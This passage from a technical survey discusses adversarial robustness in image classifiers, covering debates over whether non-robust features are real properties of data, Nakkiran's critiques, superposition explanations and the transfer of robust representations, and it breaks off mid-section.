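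Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the attack budget and the threshold. At 19/255, brightness would no longer be a robust feature even for day and night. At a smaller budget, a feature whose usefulness fell from 0.9 to 0.01 would still count as robust. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use accuracy instead of correlation and call a feature robust if an attacker can't reduce its accuracy to about zero. For example, a feature that outputs only +1 or −1 might be right on 80% of images before an attack and 30% after it. It is robust by their definition, but its usefulness falls from 0.6 to −0.4, so it is non-robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues.

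### When high accuracy requires fragility

Tsipras and colleagues proved their trade-off between clean and robust accuracy using an example with one strong input and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1. Each has the same sign as y only 51.2% of the time.

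Their average is much more accurate. It also has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, past zero, so it classifies 99.9% of cases correctly.

Suppose an attacker can change every input by up to 0.06. Shifting each weak input by that amount against the label moves the mean of their average to −0.03y, and the average's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong input moves only from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, so it keeps its sign and its 95% accuracy. By the definitions above, the attack lowers the strong input's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.84. The average, rescaled to variance 1, is the more useful feature before the attack, but its usefulness falls from 0.95 to −0.95.

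A more complex classifier can't avoid the problem. The attack gives the weak inputs exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. A typical attacked case, where the strong input is right and the weak inputs point to the wrong label, therefore looks just like a rare unattacked case where the strong input is wrong and the weak inputs are right. To be very accurate on unattacked data, a classifier has to follow the weak inputs whenever the two disagree. But the strong input is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so an attacker can exploit that rule far more often than it helps. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, which is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 19% at 99%. A classifier that uses only the strong input reaches 95% on both measures.

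This limit applies even to the best possible classifier with full knowledge of the distribution. The conflict comes from the data, so more parameters or training examples don't remove it. Rounding, which undoes the attack in Nakkiran's first task, can't help when attacked inputs look just like genuine ones.

The training objective determines which features a classifier uses. If the weak inputs have a mean of 0.04y instead of 0.03y, a support vector machine (a kind of linear classifier) that minimises the ordinary loss has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Training it to minimise the loss under attack gives 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

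The theorem doesn't show that classifiers must also trade accuracy for robustness on photographs. If the strong input always matched the label, one classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training might still not find it. Ilyas and colleagues give a simple dataset that has a perfectly accurate and robust decision boundary. Training on it with any standard loss leads to a boundary that is accurate but fragile. So a fragile network doesn't prove that its training data ruled out a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

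### Goh's two constructions

Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in real images, using the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Goh first tested the singular vectors of the data, a set of uncorrelated patterns that together describe all the images. A pattern is more robust to an ℓ2 attack when the images naturally vary more along it. Fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single pattern was both useful and non-robust. Goh then made useful, non-robust features by combining patterns in two ways.

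One construction combines many weak patterns by discarding those above a certain level of robustness and adding up the rest, each with the sign that makes it correlate positively with the label. The sum predicts the label well but is easy to reverse, much like the average of the 10,000 weak inputs. Real images therefore contain at least some features of the kind Tsipras and colleagues assumed.

The other construction mixes a robust, useful pattern with a non-robust, useless one. In the day-or-night task, an equal mix of brightness and the checkerboard score would have a usefulness of 0.42, which falls to −4.0 under attack. The mix meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its predictive power comes from brightness, which is robust. Goh concludes that the definition is flawed because it covers both a fragile predictive pattern and a robust one mixed with something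 fragile. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that one of their experiments distinguishes the two.

### A dataset built from a robust model's features

If fragility comes partly from non-robust features in the data, standard training on data without those features should produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50.

1. Adversarially train a network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its features are the values in its last hidden layer, which the output layer combines into class scores.
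2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's features for it closely match those for x.
3. Give the adjusted image the label of x.
4. Train a new network on these images in the standard way, with no attacks, and test it on ordinary test images.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so anything left over from it shouldn't help predict the label. The label should be predictable mainly from the features that the robust network uses. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a similar dataset from the features of a standard network.

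| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 at 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images built from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Standard training on the rebuilt images produced much more robust networks than standard training on the originals, and the control suggests that the rebuilding procedure alone doesn't explain this. Stronger attacks, using up to 2,500 PGD steps, lowered the score by at most two points. The results also held when the network trained on the rebuilt images had a different architecture from the one used to build them, so the images don't merely encode one network's weights.

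The new network still lacked most of the original robust network's resistance, particularly at the larger budget. Part of the gap came from testing on ordinary images instead of rebuilt ones. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 77% on the rebuilt training images, 62% on rebuilt test images and 48% on ordinary test images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. The network trained on rebuilt images scored 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at the standard budget of 8/255, where the adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. Changing the data can therefore make a network less fragile, but the researchers argue that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, which the network learns again in standard training.

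### Learning from wrong labels

A second experiment tests whether a network can learn to classify from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues started with a standard network and gave every training image a new target class, either at random or by shifting each class to the next one in the list, so that the target for every dog image was "frog". They used 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign each image to its target class, and labeled the image with that class. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

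To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. A perturbation budget of 0.5 is too small to make a dog look like a frog, so the robust features still indicate a dog. Only the features that the perturbation changed now match the label.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
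| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks also scored 55% with random targets and 44% with shifted ones on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images, so the result isn't specific to the original test set. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 animal classes, 118 of them dogs, into nine. Unless its test set was balanced, scores on it mostly reflect how well the networks recognise dogs, so the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

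The shifted targets are a stricter test than the random ones. With random targets, the visible content is unrelated to the label, but a perturbation can slightly strengthen robust features in the target's direction, and a network can learn from that. With shifted targets, anything a network learns from the visible content is wrong at test time, because it learns, for example, to label dogs as frogs. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on robust features alone and got 23.5% test accuracy from the random version but only 6.8% from the shifted one.

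This also answers Goh's objection about mixed features. If the attack reversed only a useless checkerboard and left brightness unchanged, the network would learn to associate brightness with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images. The network instead reached 43.7% accuracy, so the part the attacker can change must itself predict the class.

Ilyas and colleagues used the shifted set to compare the two kinds of feature directly. If the same network had learned from the visible content, it would predict the shifted labels. Its predictions matched the shifted labels 16.2% of the time and the true labels 43.7% of the time. When they made the attacked images with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, with 65.5% of predictions matching the shifted labels and 5.8% matching the true ones.

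Other groups have found the same basic effect. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, 2026) used random targets on five sets of medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and their networks beat chance on all five. Balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, was 59.2% on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays (chance is 50%). They didn't use shifted targets, so robust features could account for some of the accuracy.

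### From what networks can learn to what they rely on

The experiments support an argument with three premises:

1. Ordinary image datasets contain useful, non-robust features.
2. Standard training uses whatever helps to predict the label, because the loss depends only on unaltered images.
3. An attacker within the budget can reverse those features.

The real patterns a network learns from data can therefore help it generalise well and also make it fragile. This doesn't imply that every adversarial example exploits such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

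The second premise is too strong. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data with two features and varied how well each predicted the label and the size of its signal in the input. When one feature was 90% predictive and the other was 85% predictive but had a signal 64 times as large, networks relied on the weaker predictor more than the optimal classifier would. This bias grew with depth and was nearly absent in linear models. A ResNet-18 showed the same bias when the two features were coloured shapes of different sizes. How much a network uses a feature therefore depends on how easy the feature is to extract as well as how well it predicts the label.

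This should often favour robust features. In Goh's formula, a linear feature with a larger natural signal is also harder to reverse. Tsilivis and Kempe found a similar pattern in infinitely wide networks, which tend to learn robust features early in training. A more defensible premise is that standard training does nothing to exclude non-robust features, and that a network is likely to use them when they correct errors that remain after it has learned easier features.

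The first premise also doesn't establish that ordinary networks rely on such features, because a network trained on wrongly labelled images has little else to learn from. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say that a model won't necessarily learn every feature present in the data, and that some features may be learnable only by certain architectures. Their evidence points to such differences. Five architectures learned from the shifted-target images to different degrees, and those that learned more were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the network used to produce the images.

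The relabelling experiment shows that the original network, which was trained normally, responds to useful, non-robust features. The perturbations came from that network's gradients and changed its answers, and they contained patterns that generalise to new images. Engstrom and colleagues contrast this with a network that is merely oversensitive to a meaningless pattern. A new network trained on perturbations computed from such a network would learn only that pattern and fail on ordinary test images. It is less clear how much of the original network's accuracy on ordinary images depends on useful, non-robust features. The attack may make these features much stronger than they are in an unaltered photograph, so the preference for them in the shifted-target test may not carry over to normal training.

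The clearest evidence that models rely on non-robust features comes from models simple enough to inspect. Tsipras and colleagues found that a standard linear classifier on MNIST gives weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while a robust one gives them none. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe split the predictions of an infinitely wide network into a sum of separate features and measured each feature's accuracy with and without an attack. Some were useful but non-robust, and the prediction includes them by construction. But keeping only the robust features didn't make the classifier robust, so the non-robust ones can't account for all of its fragility. Practical networks also change their features much more during training than the infinite-width theory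 allows.

In practical networks, one can discourage non-robust features and measure how much accuracy falls. When Mouton and colleagues did this with the adversarial training method TRADES, clean accuracy fell by 2 to 12 percentage points. On the tissue slides it fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, but accuracy on the same slides with noise, blur and other distortions rose from 24.9% to 45.8%. The standard networks were evidently using something that helped on clean images and failed on distorted ones, which fits the account of non-robust features. However, the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much a network relies on such features. It can overstate reliance, because adversarial training is a harder task and a network may lose accuracy by being too small for it. It can also understate reliance, because a standard network may use a non-robust feature on images that it could have classified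 from robust ones.

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for reliance on non-robust features in individual images by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On 10.0% of the images, only the standard network was right, and on another 4.3%, only the robust network was. Removing high spatial frequencies reduced the standard network's accuracy on the first group from 100% to 23.7%. A milder filter raised its accuracy on the second group from zero to 31.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features help on some unaltered images and mislead on others.

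The selection of images probably exaggerates both effects. A network is likely to be only just right or only just wrong on many images where the two networks disagree, so almost any change would lower its accuracy on the 10.0% and raise it on the 4.3%. The cropping test fits this explanation. Trimming 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the misled group, but new ones replaced them, so the group stayed almost the same size. High frequencies are also only a rough stand-in for non-robust features. The fall to 23.7% is still large. The standard network kept 85.1% accuracy on images that both networks had classified correctly, but that was with a milder filter, so the two figures don't measure how much more the standard network depends on fine detail when it is right and the robust network is wrong.

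## Whether non-robust features are real properties of the data

The argument that usefulness and robustness are separate assumes that ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the label but reverse under a small attack. Critics have suggested that these patterns are faults of individual networks, traces of another network's training, or ordinary robust features that the experiments failed to exclude. A narrower version of the assumption holds. Standard attacks on undefended image classifiers mostly exploit patterns that also predict the label on new images, but some adversarial examples exploit only a fault in one network. Whether a pattern is fragile may also depend on how the network stores it.

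### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In the relabelling experiment, a new network learned to classify ordinary images from attacked images with the wrong labels. Nakkiran built adversarial examples for which this fails. The attack minimises

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten networks of the same design trained from different random starting weights. The attack has to fool f while the other ten keep giving the right answer, so it can only use weaknesses that they don't share.

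The table compares this modified attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18s. The last two columns show results from repeating the shifted-label test, where matching the true labels indicates that a model learned from the perturbations, and matching the shifted labels indicates that it learned from the visible content.

| Attack | Fools f | Fools a newly trained network | New training: matches true labels | New training: matches shifted labels |
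|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 at 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, ℓ2 at 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack fools its target almost every time, but its perturbations teach a new network nothing about the true classes.

The PGD rows also weaken one of the original findings. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the new network relied on the perturbations far more than on the visible content, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version it did the opposite. Whether a network relies more on non-robust features in this test therefore depends on details such as the norm, the budget and the number of attack steps. The 23.7% accuracy is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, even though the visible content pointed to the wrong class.

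Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image in the experiment is all black or all white (pixel values of −1 or +1), with random pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell black from white under any ℓ∞ attack of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was also robust after one pass through the data. But once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. It became fragile because it memorised the wrong labels, which requires sharp changes in the output, as in the law of robustness.

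Engstrom and colleagues, who include Ilyas, accept these results. Their claim is that an attack *can* work by reversing useful features, so fixing faults such as overfitting won't make adversarial examples disappear. They say they never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. I find this narrower claim convincing, because PGD finds useful patterns by default, while Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to avoid them. But it doesn't establish how much of a network's fragility comes from useful features and how much from faults such as overfitting.

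Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can define a second function that has the same value on every real image and the opposite value at points right beside it. This function predicts the label equally well, but a tiny perturbation reverses its value. Every dataset therefore has useful, non-robust features in the formal sense, and the definition alone can't distinguish one dataset from another. The premise is informative only if it is about features that networks find through ordinary training. The relabelling experiment supports that version, because the new network had to learn the features from examples.

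### Learning from another network's mistakes

Another objection is that the new network may simply be copying the old one. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. Wallace then kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

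The images can even come from a different task. Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels classified 91.0% of handwritten digits correctly. Wallace concludes that both results, and the relabelling experiment, are forms of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs.

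Engstrom and colleagues agree that the new network acquires the old one's features. They say this was always their hypothesis, since copying meaningless patterns wouldn't help the new network classify new images. They also cite Nakkiran's modified attack, which produces images whose labels match the attacked network's answers, just as PGD does. Yet a network trained on those images learns nothing useful, so labels that match another network's answers aren't enough to teach a network useful features.

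Wallace's smallest example shows when distillation would undermine the claim that non-robust features are real. Wallace assigned random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a network on them, and trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first. The second network recovered 23 of the 32 original labels, although random labels contain no real pattern. But it was tested on the same points that the first network had memorised, while the CIFAR-10 experiments test on new images, where copied memorisation wouldn't help.

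The objection shows that learning from wrong labels is weak evidence that the learned features are *non-robust*. A network trained on ordinary photographs of horses on grass, mislabelled "frog", can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs. A green background is a robust feature because it is easy to see and hard to remove.

### Robust features in the relabelled images

An attack can also strengthen robust features slightly, which would let a network learn from them. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature would average zero without the attack. The attack moves each image towards its new label, so the average becomes 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog", and the feature now weakly predicts the new label. If instead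 every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average is −0.9 for images labelled "cat" and 0.9 for those labelled "dog". The feature's original relationship to the labels is then reversed, and the attack is too small to correct it.

Goh got 23.5% accuracy from robust features alone, which gives a rough estimate of this leakage. The features were the ten class scores of a robust linear classifier, whose resistance to an ℓ2 attack of 0.25 can be calculated exactly. The random-label score for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, but Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the score for Restricted ImageNet. Measured against 63.3%, and above the 10% expected from guessing, the linear features account for about a quarter of the network's success. Non-linear robust features could account for more.

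The premise therefore rests mainly on the shifted-label results.

### Features that other learning methods don't use

A pattern that helps a supervised classifier might be of little use for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels:

- contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same image similar representations;
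- masked image modelling, which predicts hidden patches from the visible ones;
- diffusion models, which learn to remove added noise.

They built one version of CIFAR-10 from a robust classifier's features and another from a standard classifier's features. They trained each method on each version, then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representations. The relative score is this classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy obtained from the original images. The overall result is the lowest relative score across the three methods and ordinary supervised training, which was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones.

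Li and colleagues then extracted non-robust features from the other methods. The table shows each method's accuracy when trained on these features; guessing gives 10%.

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

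Each set of features was most useful to the learning method it came from. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained with different learning methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method and not real features. They compare these shortcuts to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a class.

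The comparison between 0.791 and 0.307 is uneven. When Li and colleagues built the robust images, they could change the starting image without limit, so the new class is plainly visible. The non-robust images could differ from their starting images by only 0.5 in ℓ2, so a picture of a dog labelled "frog" still looks like a dog. A method that never sees the labels is likely to represent the dog rather than the faint change. We would therefore expect low accuracy even if the change predicts the label perfectly.

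The poor transfer of attacks also depends partly on which attack is used. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered a supervised classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the image's contrastive representation away from its original position, lowered it to 33.2%.

Whether non-robust features are "real" depends on what "real" means. The original definition requires only that a feature correlate with the label, which depends on the images and the task but not on the learning method. By that standard non-robust features are real, and they differ from backdoors because they occur in unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues require that several learning methods can use the feature, which is closer to a test of whether it captures something general about the objects. Both standards are reasonable for different questions. Claims about the data need to specify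 the task, and claims about what networks learn also need to specify the learning method.

Li and colleagues also dispute the claim that robust features alone make a network robust. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a supervised network trained on rebuilt images scored 18.9%, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. With images rebuilt from an ℓ∞-robust classifier, robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 was only 3.5% for supervised training and 0.2% for contrastive learning.

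Crawford and colleagues' explanation was that rebuilt images still contain non-robust features. They tested it by repeating the rebuilding with the features of a network trained on rebuilt images. The new images mostly looked like their random starting images, as images built from a standard network do. This suggests that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, although the comparison was made by eye.

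### Small patterns inside larger ones

Non-robust features may be parts of recognisable patterns, even though they look like noise when an attack brings them out. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish accidental regularities of a dataset from small patterns that belong to larger ones, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The texture predicts "dog" and an attacker can easily alter it, but it normally appears only where there is a whole dog. Springer et al. describe such features as entangled with robust ones.

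To test this, they trained networks on images relabelled so that only non-robust features were useful, then tested them on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. If non-robust features were unrelated accidents, the rebuilt images shouldn't contain them, and accuracy should be no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, networks trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%, but networks trained with shifted labels, which rule out leakage, scored only 11% to 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet they scored 22% to 24%, about twice the 11% from guessing if the classes were equally common in the test set.

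The CIFAR-10 effect is small, though a network that had learned anything from the visible content should score below 10%. The bigger problem is that Crawford and colleagues found non-robust features in rebuilt images, so Springer and colleagues may have detected patterns that the procedure failed to remove rather than patterns that belong to robust features. The two explanations may be hard to separate, because if small patterns are parts of larger ones, no procedure could keep the larger ones and remove all the small ones.

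Entanglement also predicts that attacks on a slightly robust network transfer better, since such a network relies more on patterns that other networks share. Springer and colleagues confirmed this with attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, which rarely transferred from a standard ResNet-50 to other architectures but transferred far more often from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a small ℓ2 budget of about 1/16.

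Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of fine detail depends on the rest of the image. They took images that a standard network got wrong and a robust one got right, and moved their high frequencies onto images that both networks classified correctly. The combined images received the original wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. This fits the idea that a small pattern affects the network only as part of a larger structure. However, the receiving images were difficult to disrupt because the standard network already classified them correctly, often perhaps by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues also report that recombining an image's own frequencies preserved the wrong answer 99.9% of the time, but this only restores the original image.

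### Superposition

Another explanation attributes the fragility to the network's internal representation. Here "feature" means any property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or a wheel, whether or not it helps to predict the label. A layer with n units produces n numbers, which define a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the network computes a feature's strength from how far the point lies along that direction.

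If all directions are at right angles, activating one feature doesn't affect the reading of any other, but only n directions can be at right angles in n dimensions. A network can store more features by using directions that are only roughly perpendicular. This is superposition. With features of strength aᵢ in directions vᵢ of length 1, the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

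The sum is interference, and it stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. Suppose feature j overlaps with 400 others by 0.05 each. If five of them are active at strength 1, they add at most 0.25 to the reading of feature j, which the network can ignore by setting a threshold. An attacker who activates all 400 at strength 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if feature j were fully present. Small effects add up the same way in a linear classifier.

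In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Such networks store more features per dimension when features are rarely active, and those that stored more were more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and a standard network had about twice as much interference between features as a robust one. The arrangement of features also mattered, since vulnerability dipped when pairs of features shared a dimension in opposite directions.

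In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a task in which the input lists evidence for each of k classes and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this information through m numbers. They derived the best ℓ2 attack from the class directions, and PGD's perturbations matched it closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When m equalled k, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct one. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were independent and 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their class directions in the same way.

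Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of a pattern in the data. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. The data still matter, because correlations between features influence which ones overlap. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition can also explain the relabelling result, since an attack activates combinations of features that are each useful, but they didn't test this.

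The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's effects on the scores of uninvolved classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of dimensions in this layer, so overlap between class directions probably isn't why they are vulnerable, unless strong regularisation leaves most of those dimensions unused. Features in earlier layers could still interfere with each other. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

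Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with different attack budgets. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They say they know of no other explanation, but there is one in the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, there is less to reconstruct, and the lower superposition is a result of the greater robustness rather than its cause.

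### What less superposition would cost

If robustness requires less superposition, a robust network of a given width can represent fewer features. Suppose a layer of 512 units stores 2,560 features. Without superposition, it could store only 512. Keeping all 2,560 would take five times as many units and, if every unit connects to every other, 25 times as many weights. Gorton and Lewis describe this trade-off as unavoidable if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples.

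This would explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and why larger networks recover some of the loss. It would also explain why size alone does so little to make undefended networks robust, because standard training can use the extra dimensions to store more features just as tightly. The 25-fold figure is an extreme case, because adversarial training reduced superposition in the small networks without removing it.

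The results on network shape are harder to reconcile with the superposition account, which suggests that narrow layers might be more crowded with features and therefore more fragile. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks were, up to a point, more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same amount of computation. Narrowing the last stage of a WideResNet also improved robustness. These findings don't refute the superposition account, because a narrower network may also represent fewer features, and none of these experiments measured features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis tested only one size of ResNet, so the predicted link between width, superposition and robustness remains untested in image classifiers.

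### Sorting individual adversarial examples

If both useful patterns and network-specific faults cause adversarial examples, it should be possible to estimate how often each does. Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design and procedure as the attacked one, and averaged their predictions. For each successful attack, they measured how far the average prediction moved and divided this by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks' predictions also change class, while a score near zero means that only the attacked network's prediction does, which they call an adversarial bug.

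The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
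| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At the standard budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the undefended network exploited something the other networks shared. Faults of its own were common only under weaker attacks, most of which failed at 1/255. Against the adversarially trained network, more than a third of successful attacks at 8/255 still exploited network-specific faults.

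A second test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Images from ordinary PGD kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while images from Nakkiran's modified attack returned to the correct label 86% of the time. A pattern that predicts the class should survive such changes, since the network was trained on images altered in the same ways.

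The score measures whether networks share a weakness, but a shared weakness may not be a useful feature. The comparison networks have the same design and training data, so they could share a fault. If the data cause networks to overlap features in similar ways, as in the experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, an attack that exploits interference would also score high. Crawford and colleagues themselves expect the two kinds of adversarial example to lie on a continuum.

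The SAM results show that the two weaknesses can respond differently to training. SAM reduced the share of bugs at small budgets and raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But altering features that the other networks shared still took an average ℓ∞ change of about 3.3/255, compared with 13/255 after adversarial training.

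## Whether a robustness score tells which features a model learned

Among networks that have all had adversarial training, higher robust accuracy doesn't reliably indicate more useful or more human-like features. There is strong evidence that adversarial training changes the features a network learns, and weaker evidence that robust networks of different designs learn the same ones.

### Reconstructing images from a robust representation

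Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used the search with which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 to test what a network's representation (the values in its last hidden layer) captures. From a starting image x₁ and an unrelated target image x₂, the search finds the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖,

where R(x) is the representation of x.

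With a standard ResNet-50, the search changes the starting image so little that a person still sees the same picture, but the altered image's representation nearly matches the target's. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the result takes on recognisable shapes and textures from the target. The search also works from random noise, and for targets from classes absent from the training data.

Part of this follows from robustness. If small changes can't move the representation far, matching a very different image must take a large change. But adversarial training covers only small changes, and Engstrom and colleagues needed changes far larger than those allowed in training to match the target closely. Robustness doesn't guarantee that such a large change will make the image look like the target, so the resemblance is a separate finding about the features.

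Engstrom and colleagues also adjusted images to maximise a single value in the representation. With the standard network, the results mostly looked meaningless. With the robust network, maximising a given value produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, from different starting images. The test photographs where that value was highest showed the pattern too. Earlier methods had produced clearer pictures from standard networks by favouring smooth or natural-looking images, but this makes it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network and how much from the added preference.

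This evidence consists mainly of example pictures. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas Gomez, 2022) adds a more general test, in which a second network learns to reconstruct images from representations. Reconstructions from robust features were substantially better for AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet. Both experiments show what information a representation contains, but the output layer may use only some of it.

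### Reusing robust features for new tasks

A more practical test of features is whether they help with tasks the network wasn't trained for. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) applied standard and adversarially trained ImageNet networks to 12 other image datasets. In one version they trained only a linear classifier on the network's fixed representation, and in the other they continued training the whole network on the new task.

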